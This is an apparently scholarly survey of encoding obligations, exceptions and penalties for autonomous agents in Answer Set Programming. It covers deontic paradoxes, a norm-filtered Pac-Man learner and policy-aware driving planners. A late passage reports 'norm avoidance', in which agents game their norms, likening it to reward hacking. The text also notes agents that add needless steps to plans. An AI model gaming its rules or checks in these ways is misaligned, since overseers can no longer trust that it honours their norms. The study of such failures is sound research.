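A condition can also list events that suspend it. For example, a programmer could list a fire so that the agent would not withhold water from people trying to put it out. Costantini's own example is a robot whose battery should last six hours after a recharge. If the battery runs low during normal work, the robot stops and warns its user of a possible fault. If the robot has been doing exceptionally heavy work, such as drying a flooded floor, it goes to recharge instead.

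Costantini's experiments compare the speed of a DALI program and a plain Prolog program on a queue of up to 500 items that must not contain duplicates. DALI was faster on the larger queues. But the DALI program she prints has no temporal condition. It uses DALI's record of past actions to look for a duplicate before each insertion, so the results show little about how much time periodic tests take. They also don't show whether the checks make an agent behave more ethically.

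The checks are reliable only if the designer has thought of the right conditions and the agent's records are accurate. The conditions are also part of the agent's program, so an agent that can change its program must not change those conditions.

They also have to say what the designer means. One of Costantini's most important conditions is supposed to make an agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. She prints it like this:

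```
ALWAYS goal(G), not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
       ÷ drop(G)
```

The reaction runs when the condition fails, according to her definition. The condition fails for a goal that the designer specified and the user approved, so the agent would drop exactly the goals it should keep. Replacing `ALWAYS` with `NEVER` corrects the error.

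## Obligations, conflicts and breaches: a rule-following Pac-Man

Costantini's condition on the water supply includes a reaction for when the level is already too low. Many everyday norms have the same structure. Someone who misses an appointment should apologize, and a driver who dents a parked car should report it. These are contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone breaks another obligation. They pose some of the hardest problems in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

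The best-known system, standard deontic logic, goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the 1950s. It adds an operator O to classical logic, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which people do all that they should. It follows that p and its opposite can't both be obligatory, and that if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q) (the "consequence rule" from here on).

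*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) lists twelve puzzles that cause problems for this logic and works through three of them.

In Ross's paradox, a person ought to mail a letter. Mailing it implies mailing it or burning it, so by the consequence rule the person also ought to mail or burn it. Someone who fails to mail the letter could then meet this second obligation by burning it.

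In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child suddenly has to go to hospital. Going to the hospital is obligatory and implies missing the dinner, so the consequence rule makes missing the dinner obligatory. Keeping the promise is also obligatory, and from this contradiction the logic derives that everything is obligatory.

The third puzzle is about a holiday cottage with three rules. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the third is an exception. By the sea, a fence of any colour is fine. Inland, a white fence is still a breach, though a lesser one than a green fence. Standard deontic logic can't express this because, once there is a fence, the obligation to have a white one implies an obligation to have a fence, which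 contradicts the first rule.

### Penalties for missing obligations

Hatschka and colleagues solve the puzzles in ASP with the solver DLV, which writes a weight of 1 at level 2 as `[1:2]` where the bedroom program had `[1@2]`. All their programs share eleven rules, called the common core (with longer names here than in the original):

```
obl(X)  | -obl(X)  :- act(X).
forb(X) | -forb(X) :- act(X).
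do(X)   | -do(X)   :- act(X).
:- obl(X), forb(X).
:- forb(X), do(X).
-possible(X) :- -do(X), act(X).
:- obl(X), -possible(X).
:- do(X), -possible(X).
happens(X) :- do(X).
:~ obl(X).  [1:1]
:~ forb(X). [1:1]
```

The vertical bar means "or". For every action under consideration (`act`), the first three rules make the solver guess whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The constraints leave four possible combinations for a single action: obligatory and done, forbidden and not done, neither obligatory nor forbidden but done, and neither obligatory nor forbidden and not done. The last two rules add a small penalty for every obligation and prohibition, so none arises without a reason.

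The reasons are the norms, which are weak constraints on higher levels. This one obliges the agent to mail the letter:

```
:~ -obl(mail). [1:2]
```

It penalizes an answer set in which mailing is not obligatory. This penalty serves the norm's purpose, getting the letter mailed, because the core allows an action to be obligatory only if the agent does it. The solver can therefore avoid the penalty only by having the agent mail the letter.

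With `mail` and `burn` as the possible actions, the program has two best answer sets. The agent mails the letter in both and also burns it in one, unless the programmer adds a constraint against doing both. Burning it isn't obligatory in either. If the programmer adds the fact that the agent doesn't mail the letter, burning it doesn't reduce the penalty at level 2, which is 1 either way.

Hatschka and colleagues sort obligations into six kinds and give a pattern for each. For prohibitions, `forb` replaces `obl`.

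| Kind of obligation | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | mail the letter | `:~ -obl(a). [w:l]` |
| Conditional | wear a suit at a formal event | `:~ -obl(a), condition. [w:l]` |
| Disjunction | bring dessert or salad | `:~ -obl(a), -obl(b). [w:l]` |
| Conjunction, where half is worthless | carry licence and registration | `:~ not conj. [w:l]` with `conj :- obl(a), obl(b).` |
| With an exception | no fence, unless by the sea | `:~ -obl(a), not exception. [1:2]` |
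| Contrary-to-duty | if you don't go, call | `:~ -do(a), -obl(b). [1:2]` |

### Setting the priorities

To assign the levels, the programmer lists which norms conflict and which should take priority in each conflict. Norms that don't take priority over any other go on level 2. Norms that take priority only over level 2 norms go on level 3, and the programmer continues upwards in the same way.

In *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, Hatschka (2022) applies this to eight norms for drivers. Making way for an ambulance is on level 4. Stopping at a red light and giving first aid are on level 3. The other five are on level 2, including the prohibition on causing damage and the obligation to have suitable tyres in winter.

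Damage ranks no higher than tyres because no conflict in the list involves damage. The levels are set only for the conflicts that the programmer thought of, and they can give the wrong result in others. Suppose the car can only make room for the ambulance by hitting something, which the programmer could add as `do(damage) :- do(move).` The program would choose the collision, because the penalty for a missing obligation to move is at level 4, while the penalty for a missing prohibition on damage is at level 2. This may be right if the collision would only scratch a bumper, but the program would make the same choice if the car were about to hit a cyclist.

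When several minor obligations together should count as much as a major one, the programmer can put them all on the same priority level and give each a weight, as with the intrusions that together outweigh a neglected emergency.

Hatschka and colleagues expect their method to transfer easily to other solvers. However, DLV adds up all violated weak constraints, while clingo counts identical labels only once (which is why the bedroom program had an R in its labels). If a programmer copied two norms into clingo with the plain label `[1@2]`, clingo would penalize breaking both no more than breaking one.

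### Plato's dilemma, line by line

These lines, added to the core, describe the parent's situation:

```
:~ -obl(help), happens(emergency). [1:3]
:~ -obl(meet). [1:2]
act(meet).
act(help).
:- do(help), do(meet).
happens(emergency).
```

The first line is a conditional obligation to help the child in an emergency, and the second is the dinner promise, one level lower. The next two declare the actions. The constraint rules out doing both, and the final fact reports the emergency. The solver has four combinations of obligations to consider:

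| Obligatory | Penalty at level 3 | Penalty at level 2 | Penalty at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| hospital only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dinner only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both were obligatory, the parent would have to do both, which the constraint forbids. Of the other three options, only the hospital has no penalty at level 3, so it is preferred. Without the emergency, the first norm would carry no penalty and the parent would go to dinner.

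### Where the breach goes

The winning answer set contains `-obl(meet)`, which means that the dinner is not obligatory. According to the program, then, the parent hasn't broken a promise at all, even for a good reason.

In any program built on the core, no answer set can contain both an obligation and its breach. If the agent doesn't do X, the core derives `-possible(X)`, and a second rule forbids X from being both obligatory and not possible. Hatschka traces the second rule to Kant's principle that people can only be obliged to do what is in their power. But the core derives `-possible(X)` whenever the agent doesn't do X, so it treats somebody who refuses to help exactly like somebody who can't.

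The result is most striking in Forrester's paradox. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Smith does kill Jones. The only best answer set contains `do(kill)`, an obligation to kill gently, and `-forb(kill)`, which means that the killing is not forbidden. The only sign of wrongdoing is a penalty of 1 at level 2. In a program with five norms on that level, like the one for drivers, this number doesn't show which norm was broken.

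Hatschka defends this by appealing to the meaning of "obligatory", which in these programs applies to whatever belongs to the best available conduct. A less important obligation therefore lapses when it conflicts with a more important one. That is reasonable for an agent deciding what to do next, since the parent needs one instruction, but it is poorly suited to judging what somebody has done. Hatschka notes that an earlier agent language, IMPACT, lets an obligation stand even when the agent doesn't fulfil it.

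Contrary-to-duty obligations suffer too. Since no atom represents a breach, the rule about white fences has to refer to the fence itself:

```
:~ -forb(fence), not location(sea). [1:2]
:~ do(fence), -obl(white_fence), not location(sea). [1:2]
act(fence).
act(white_fence).
```

The programmer has to repeat the seaside exception in the second line. Otherwise, a permitted fence by the sea would have to be white. This is easy with one exception, but for a norm with ten exceptions and three contrary-to-duty obligations, the programmer has to write every exception in four places.

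The program handles the intended cases correctly. A fence inland has to be white and still incurs a penalty, while a fence by the sea can be any colour. But no rule connects `white_fence` to `fence`, so if nobody has built anything, one of the best inland answer sets has a white fence and no fence. Adding the rule `do(fence) :- do(white_fence).` fixes this, and Hatschka includes the equivalent rule for gentle killing.

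The driving program offers a way to represent a breach. When the driver has already damaged another car, Hatschka enters this as `happens(damage)` instead of `do(damage)`. The core forbids only doing what is forbidden, so the damage and the prohibition on it can both hold. A programmer could record past breaches as events this way and use `do` only for choices that are still open.

### A hard constraint with a switch

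Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, take a more direct approach and treat a norm as a restriction on which worlds are acceptable. This is their response to the puzzle of how there could be a logic of norms if, as some philosophers hold, norms are neither true nor false. An obligation to do p becomes the hard constraint `:- not p`, which checks whether p holds but never derives it. The encoding needs no obligation predicates or common core.

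A hard constraint requiring p would leave a program with no answer set after a breach, so the encoding adds a condition c that switches the constraint off, as in `:- not p, not c`. The parent's promise could be written as `:- not meet, not emergency`. The programmer states directly what overrides the promise, without a system of levels.

Both groups encode Chisholm's paradox, so it is a good test of how they differ. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. In standard deontic logic it follows that he ought to tell them and also that he ought not to. This is the program by Gupta and colleagues:

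```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line acts as a constraint. If nothing else in the program derives `go` or `-go`, the rule derives `-go`, which makes the rule's own condition false, so there is no answer set. If `-go` follows from something else, as it does from the last line, the rule has no effect and the obligation to go no longer applies. The program allows either choice about whether Jones tells the neighbours, but the third line leaves only the answer set in which he doesn't.

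Hatschka adds these lines to the core:

```
:~ -obl(go). [1:2]
:~ do(go), -obl(tell). [1:2]
:~ -do(go), -forb(tell). [1:2]
-do(go).
act(go).
act(tell).
```

Again Jones doesn't tell the neighbours. The two programs part ways when the facts change.

| Facts | Gupta and colleagues | Hatschka |
|---|---|---|
| Jones doesn't go | he doesn't tell | he doesn't tell, penalty 1 at level 2 |
| Nothing is settled yet | he goes and tells, or does neither | he goes and tells, no penalty at level 2 |
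| He doesn't go but tells anyway | no answer set | one answer set, penalty 2 at level 2 |

The second row matters most for a machine that has to choose. Gupta and colleagues report both worlds as acceptable, and nothing in the program ranks them. Staying at home switches off the obligation to go, so an agent can satisfy the program by not going. In the weak-constraint version, Jones has to go. In the third row, Jones commits a second breach, this time of an obligation that can't be switched off. The hard constraint then removes every answer set, while the weak constraint adds another penalty and still returns a result.

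In a longer example, Gupta and colleagues tie the switch to an excuse instead of the breach itself. Jones has borrowed Smith's car and should return it by noon. Simplified, the rules are:

```
fail_by_noon :- returned(T), T > 12, not fail_by_noon.
fail_by_noon :- sick(S), S <= 12.
```

If Jones falls ill at 8 and returns the car at 14, the second rule derives `fail_by_noon`, so the first no longer blocks the answer set. If he is late without being ill, there is no answer set. The obligation now has an effect, but the program can represent a breach only if the programmer foresaw the excuse. The name `fail_by_noon` is slightly misleading, because the illness makes it true even if Jones returns the car at 10.

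For this work they use s(CASP), an ASP system that reasons backwards from a query without first grounding the program. It returns only the part of an answer set needed to answer the query, along with a tree of reasons. For the late return, the tree contains the failure and the illness that explains it, which is much more informative than a penalty of 1 at level 2.

The direct translation loses some distinctions. In another example, anyone required to wear a protective suit must evacuate when the alarm sounds. Gupta and colleagues translate "is required to wear a suit" as `hazmat`, the same atom that represents wearing one, so a visitor who puts on a suit for fun in a safe area would also have to evacuate.

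### Filtering Pac-Man's moves

Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-Man. In the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, try to catch him. After eating a large pellet, he can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. During that time, the ghosts are scared and move at half speed. The score falls as time passes, and losing the game subtracts 500 points.

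The "ethical" rules limit which ghosts Pac-Man may eat. A vegan Pac-Man may not eat any. A vegetarian one may eat the orange ghost, which counts as cheese, but not the blue one.

The player is a reinforcement learner, trained through rewards in 250 practice games. Before each move, a supervisor works out which moves comply with the norms, and the player takes the compliant move it rates highest. If no move complies, the supervisor gives the player the least bad ones. Neufeld and others built the original supervisor in 2021 with defeasible deontic logic, in which rules hold by default unless other rules block them. Hatschka and colleagues kept the game and the interface and replaced this logic with DLV.

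"Do not eat the blue ghost" is a single line in their notation, but it doesn't determine which way to turn. Hatschka had to translate it into prohibitions on moves:

| Position of the scared ghost | Forbidden move | Level |
|---|---|---|
| up to one step away in a straight line | towards the ghost | 4 |
| up to one step away in a straight line | stopping, since the ghost may walk into Pac-Man | 2 |
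| up to two steps away in a straight line | towards the ghost | 3 |
| around a corner | either direction that leads towards it | 3 |

A hard constraint ensures that at least one of the five options (four directions and stopping) stays open. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost directly on each side, the solver drops the prohibition with the lowest level, and Pac-Man stops in case the ghosts turn around.

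The first version needed 32 weak constraints for the blue ghost alone. Subtraction did not work in the Java version of DLV, so the surrounding Java program calculated the distances and passed them to DLV as facts. This reduced the total to 17 weak constraints for both ghosts. Hatschka and colleagues consider the size of such programs a main limitation of the method. They also doubt that the method suits obligations to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, where the agent has to foresee the rain.

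A third set of norms, "weak vegan", tests exceptions. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, and it must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost. After eating one, it must stop for one move. The norm protecting the blue ghost is on level 3, and the other norms are on level 2.

Each supervisor guided the player through 1,000 games.

| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Highest score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Average time |
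|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 1,708 | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 1,217 | 1,538 | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,413.80 | 1,742 | 10 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1,751 | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | ASP | 89.9% | 1,204 | 1,731 | 2 | 43 | 6.7 s |

Both supervisors work, with Pac-Man eating totals of 43 and 31 ghosts in 1,000 games under the vegan rule. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, which trained a second model to follow that rule, Pac-Man ate around two ghosts per game when the second model had little influence.

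The difference between those two totals and the half-point difference in games won could both easily be luck. The vegetarian results are clearer. With the ASP supervisor, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost instead of ten but lost 34 more games. Hatschka and colleagues suspect that it now prefers losing to eating the blue ghost. The norms don't mention survival, so the player can consider its own survival only when choosing among the moves that the filter lets through. By leaving survival out of the norms, the programmer gave sparing the ghosts priority over winning.

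The weak vegan norms show the effect of the levels. Under them, Pac-Man ate fewer blue ghosts (2 instead of 13) and more orange ones (43 instead of 18) than under the vegan norms. The score fell slightly, which Hatschka and colleagues attribute to the compulsory stops.

Some of the remaining violations occur because the filter looks only one move ahead. If Pac-Man and a ghost approach a large pellet from perpendicular directions, the filter permits Pac-Man's move because the ghost isn't scared yet. Pac-Man then eats the pellet and, immediately afterwards, the ghost. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to check what could happen after a permitted move.

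### From filtering to training

Later work has moved the norms into training. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, combines reinforcement learning with ASP and deontic logic in a game about crossing a frozen lake, extended with moving obstacles. Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, checks each state the learner visits for violations and reports them to the learner, which can then develop a strategy that puts compliance before reward. Unlike the common core, this approach needs an explicit record of each breach for the learner to learn from.

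The Pinocchio thesis builds on this with a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisors represent stakeholders with different views and argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The thesis also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms, for instance by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. It compares this to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted, and proposes ways to counter norm avoidance during training.

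Under the weak vegan norms, eating one ghost makes it permissible to eat every later orange ghost, so a player trained under these norms could learn to accept one early breach for the points that follow. A player that learned the game before the filter was added has had no chance to discover this.

The switches of Gupta and colleagues can be abused in the same way. One of their examples is a debtor who owes ten dollars tonight but has just gambled everything away. The fact `broke` switches off the obligation to pay, as it would for somebody who had been robbed. To treat the two differently, the program would also need to represent how the debtor became broke.

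## Planning under policies and penalties

The Pac-Man supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can permit a harmless move that leads straight to a violation. A planner chooses the whole sequence of actions before the agent starts. In ASP, the programmer describes the actions and their effects, sets a maximum number of steps, and adds lines like these:

```
1 {occurs(A,I) : agent_action(A)} 1 :- step(I).
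success :- goal(I).
:- not success.
```

The first line makes the solver pick exactly one action for every step I, and the constraint rejects any answer set in which the agent never reaches its goal. Each remaining answer set is a plan. Daniela Inclezan and colleagues at Miami University in Ohio have added norms to such planners. They write the norms in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008.

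### Strict and default rules

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) uses Gelfond and Lobo's example of a military policy. Officers may not command a mission they authorized, but colonels may. A military observer can never authorize a mission.

```
d1(C,M): normally -permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)
d2(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)
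prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M))
-permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)
```

The word `normally` marks a default rule. The last rule is strict, so it has no exceptions, and it would override any default rule that conflicted with it. The `prefer` line makes d2 override d1. In ASP, d1 and the preference become roughly this:

```
-permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) :- authorized(C,M),
        not ab(d1(C,M)), not permitted(assume_comm(C,M)).
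ab(d1(C,M)) :- colonel(C), mission(M).
```

The atom `ab` stands for "abnormal" and disables d1 for colonels. Without the preference, the program would have two answer sets for a colonel who authorized a mission, one that permits taking command and one that forbids it. If both rules were strict, the program would derive a contradiction and have no answer set. Inclezan's program looks for such conflicts and shows the policy's author the English sentences that cause them.

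An action falls into one of three classes, depending on what the policy shows about it.

| The program derives | Class |
|---|---|
| `permitted` | strongly compliant |
| neither | underspecified |
| `-permitted` | non-compliant |

AOPL would put giving the untested drug Delta in a class between compliant and non-compliant actions, which the treatment program lacked. For obligations, AOPL has only two classes, compliant and non-compliant. The agent complies if it does everything it is obliged to do and nothing it is obliged to avoid.

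A plan is strongly compliant if all its actions are strongly compliant, and weakly compliant if none is forbidden. Gelfond and Lobo defined compliance only for permissions, and Meyer and Inclezan (2021) set out to extend the definition to obligations in *APIA*. Gelfond and Lobo's language also doesn't connect permissions with obligations. Inclezan adds a rule that officers must command a mission if a superior orders them to. An ordinary officer who authorized the mission and then receives the order is both obliged and forbidden to command it. The solver accepts this because `obl` and `permitted` are separate predicates, so Inclezan has to check for such cases explicitly.

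### How far to put compliance before speed

Suppose an agent's goal is to get from room 1 to room 3. It can make four moves that the policy explicitly permits, or two moves, at least one of which isn't explicitly permitted. The better route depends on how much the agent should value explicit permission. In *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Inclezan, Harders and Tummala let a human controller decide this by choosing a behaviour mode.

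| Mode | Never does | Priorities among the remaining plans | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | anything not explicitly permitted, or any breach of an obligation | shortest plan | four moves |
| Cautious | anything forbidden, or any breach of an obligation | highest share of explicitly permitted actions, then shortest plan | four moves |
| Pragmatic | the same as cautious | shortest plan, then highest share of explicitly permitted actions | two moves |
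| Lazy | any breach of an obligation | lowest share of forbidden actions, then shortest plan | two moves |
| Non-conforming | no restrictions | shortest plan | two moves |

In eleven test scenarios with a self-driving car, the paranoid mode never found a plan, because traffic rules mostly state what is forbidden and seldom list what is allowed. The cautious mode can add unnecessary actions to a plan. In one scenario, an agent in a building took ten actions instead of the four it needed, making a detour only to unlock a door. The policy explicitly permitted unlocking, so the detour raised the share of approved actions. Inclezan and colleagues compare this to seeking a reward for good behaviour.

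The lazy mode can fail in the same way, with worse results. A plan with one forbidden action out of two scores 50%, and a plan with two out of ten scores 20%, so the lazy agent prefers the plan with twice as many breaches. Counting forbidden actions instead of using their percentage would prevent this.

A controller may want to change an agent's behavior mode halfway through a task. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) demonstrates this with a mining robot that must collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a grid of nine squares. In Safe mode it enters only low-risk squares and needs 14 actions. In Normal mode it also enters medium-risk squares and needs 12. In Risky mode it ignores both the risks and the required order, and needs 7.

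When the controller switches modes, the program keeps the record of the robot's actions and plans again from that step. It evaluates earlier actions under the mode in force when the robot took them. A robot that starts in Safe mode, switches to Normal after collecting the gold and to Risky after collecting the silver finishes in 10 actions. Each switch requires another run of the solver. In one scenario, planning took 1.7 seconds in Safe mode alone and 2.6 seconds with a switch to Normal.

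The robot does not anticipate a change of mode. If the silver is on a medium-risk square, a robot in Safe mode collects the gold and then waits indefinitely. A human therefore decides whether to take risks, but choosing Risky mode suspends every norm.

### The least serious breach

For a car, suspending every norm is dangerous. In Risky mode, a car treats three four-move routes as equally good, although one drives through a crossing while people are on it, another enters a "Do not enter" street and speeds, and the last enters the same street but keeps to the speed limit on the final road. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, distinguish such plans by attaching penalties to the rules. Rolling through a stop sign costs 2 points, and entering a "Do not enter" street or running a red light costs 3. Where the limit is below 55 mph, speeding costs 1 point for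 less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19, and 3 for 20 or more, with the first 5 mph free. Slightly simplified and with longer variable names, the main lines are:

```
add_penalty(Rule,Points,Step) :- penalty(Rule,Points), holds(Rule,Step),
        occurs(Action,Step), head(Rule,neg(permitted(Action))).
:~ add_penalty(Rule,Points,Step), penalty_priority(Level). [Points@Level,Rule,Step]
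:~ add_time(Units,Step), time_priority(Level). [Units@Level,Step]
```

The first line adds a policy rule's penalty points when the rule applies at some step and the agent takes an action it forbids. Similar rules cover obligations. The weak constraints then minimize penalties and travel time. In an emergency, time is on priority level 2 and penalties are on level 1. Otherwise the levels are reversed.

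In the worked example, a car has to get from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and a school bus stops between locations 14 and 13 at step 3. Driving along one road takes 5 units of time above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph, and 15 units at lower speeds. Stopping takes 2. This is the emergency plan:

| Step | Action | Speed limit | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
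| 0 | drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 | 10 | 3 for the sign, 3 for speeding |
| 1 | drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| | Total | | 30 | 15 |

Without an emergency, the car takes a detour and breaks no rule:

| Step | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drive from 6 to 11 at 15 mph | 15 |
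| 1 | drive from 11 to 12 at 65 mph | 5 |
| 2 | drive from 12 to 14 at 15 mph | 15 |
| 3 | stop at 14 for the school bus | 2 |
| 4 | drive from 14 to 13 at 25 mph | 15 |
| 5 | drive from 13 to 10 at 15 mph | 15 |
| | Total | 67 |

The emergency plan does not really minimize the seriousness of the breaches. At 65 mph, the car would cover the last road in the same 5 units and pay the same 3 points, so the program has no reason to prefer 65 to 85 in a 25 mph zone. The time scale is too coarse to reward the extra speed, and the penalty scale stops rising at 20 mph over the limit. (By the same scales, 85 mph on the two 15 mph roads would save another 10 units at no extra penalty. The program may limit the speeds available there, but the article doesn't print such a rule.)

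The two modes also skip some reasonable compromises. With the same times and penalties, the car could choose any of these plans:

| Plan | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal detour | 67 | 0 |
| "Do not enter" street, within the speed limits | 55 | 3 |
| The same, but at 65 mph on the last road | 45 | 6 |
| Emergency plan | 30 | 15 |

If a patient has to reach hospital within 45 time units, a plan with 6 penalty points is enough. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a further mode for such cases, which minimizes the penalty within a maximum time. Their printed constraint for this mode misspells `cumulative_time` as `culumative_time`, so the deadline would have no effect, but the error is easy to correct.

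### Run times

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, which has behaviour modes but no penalties. Each reported time is an average over ten runs, and the ranges cover all scenarios and modes.

| Test | Earlier planner | With penalties | With penalties, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms in a building | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.2–0.4 s | not reported |
| Traffic, 6 possible speeds | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
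| Traffic, 11 possible speeds | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

In driving scenarios, penalties make planning slower because the solver has to compare speeds as well as routes. The earlier planner accepts the first speeds it finds that give a short enough plan, so it sometimes has the car drive at 5 mph in a 25 mph zone. Spending a few seconds on planning is acceptable before a journey but far too long when somebody steps into the road.

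The revised version applies a rule only when the agent could physically do what the rule mentions. Tummala and Inclezan present this as a way to save time, but it also corrects a mistake. As printed, the original rule obliges the car to stop at location L whenever pedestrians are crossing there, but it doesn't include the condition that the car is at L, so it would penalize a car that is somewhere else.

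### Duty or price

A driver who budgets for parking fines treats them as fees for permission to park, not as sanctions for parking where one shouldn't. The worry is that a planning agent could treat penalties the same way. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) explain in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* that even a strict rule is not a constraint in the ASP sense. A strict rule has no exceptions, but the agent can still break it and incur the penalty.

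The record of the breach does preserve part of the difference. The atom `add_penalty(r3(6,8,45),3,0)` identifies the broken rule and the step, and the rule still holds at that step. In Hatschka's common core, by contrast, an obligation disappears when the agent doesn't fulfil it. But none of the traffic rules requires the car to report a breach or make amends, and the solver compares plans only by the size of their penalties.

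Merhout and Inclezan's own example, a program that schedules nurses, shows how this can go wrong. Understaffing a shift is strictly forbidden and carries a penalty of 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse. Ignoring a nurse's preference carries a penalty of 3 points. They set the staffing penalty higher because understaffing threatens the hospital's operations more. However, the program adds up all penalties, so leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 points and ignoring three preferences adds 9. If these are the only options, the program understaffs the shift despite the strict prohibition. Putting staffing on a higher priority level would prevent this.

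Tummala and Inclezan do put time and penalties on separate priority levels, so the two are not weighed against each other. Without an emergency, the car would take any detour to avoid a single penalty point, as one would expect it to treat a duty. In an emergency, it would accept any number of points to save one unit of time. The rules then have less force than they would if points were weighed against time, since that would at least discourage fifteen points' worth of breaches for a trivial gain.

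Penalties can also help explain a schedule. If somebody asks why nurse Zelda has 3 February off, Merhout and Inclezan's program solves the problem again with her working that day and reports the new penalty, for ignoring her wish to have Saturdays off. Nine of the twelve people surveyed said this explanation made sense at once. For another nurse, the solver timed out, so the program used the best schedule found so far. It still reported that "all possible schedules" would violate a policy, which an unfinished search can't establish.

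### Breaking rules in an emergency

The main argument for letting an agent break rules is that it may otherwise be unable to help. Tummala and Inclezan are thinking of rescue operations, where the only plan that succeeds in time may break a rule. If every norm were a hard constraint, the planner would then return no plan, even if the only obstacle were a "Do not enter" sign on an empty street. Tummala and Inclezan also want to simulate people, who often break rules when the penalty is low, so that policymakers can find weaknesses in a policy before adopting it.

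One objection is that AOPL already has a better tool, a preferred rule that overrides a default. In the building example, a default rule forbids entering a burning room, and a preferred rule lifts the prohibition for an agent in protective equipment. A policy could exempt ambulances from the "Do not enter" rule in the same way. The exemption would then be public and could have conditions, such as a working siren. By contrast, the controller can add the fact `emergency` without meeting any condition, and the car then starts to ignore rules that other drivers rely on.

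Exemptions alone aren't enough, though, because nobody can write one for every emergency in advance. Penalties are most defensible when they are used for cases the policy's writers didn't foresee and combined with a deadline, so that the car breaks only the rules it has to. The order of actions also matters. Inclezan and colleagues mention a proposal by Meyer and Inclezan to schedule less compliant actions late in a plan, because somebody else may achieve the goal before the agent has to break a rule.

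Harm to people gets special treatment. Tummala and Inclezan give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a high penalty, such as 50 points, and add a constraint:

```
:- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks one of these rules, even in an emergency. For trolley cases, where every option harms somebody, a weak constraint on level 3 replaces it and takes priority over both time and ordinary penalties.

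In one test, the car must get from location 6 to location 4 while people are crossing at location 5. The earlier planner's Risky car drives through the crossing. The car with penalties stops, and by the article's time scale it still arrives sooner, after 17 units instead of 20, because it drives faster on both roads. But it approaches the crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. The constraint that protects people covers only breaches of rules that somebody has marked, and the speed limit is not one of them. The model does not include braking distance or the chance of an accident, so the approach counts as an ordinary 3-point offence.

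### When the norms change

In these planners, the policy stays fixed while the agent plans, and the policy's author resolves conflicts by writing preferences. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, consider people who keep changing their instructions. For example, Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. She shouldn't have to restate the whole policy or rank the two statements.

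Their system isn't written in ASP, but it uses default negation in a similar way. It treats sharing as impermissible unless it can derive a permission that nothing defeats. A prohibition defeats a permission in either of two situations:

- The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission allows.
- The prohibition covers only part of what the permission allows. In this case, it wins for that part, whichever came first.

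A later permission can therefore make an exception to a broader prohibition, as with Karli's husband, but not if the two merely overlap. In one test dialogue, Plato says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." The later permission doesn't override the prohibition because it applies to everyone rather than to Socrates in particular. Plato would have to say that the assistant may tell Socrates about juice. This caution suits private information, where a wrong refusal is usually easier to repair than a wrong disclosure.

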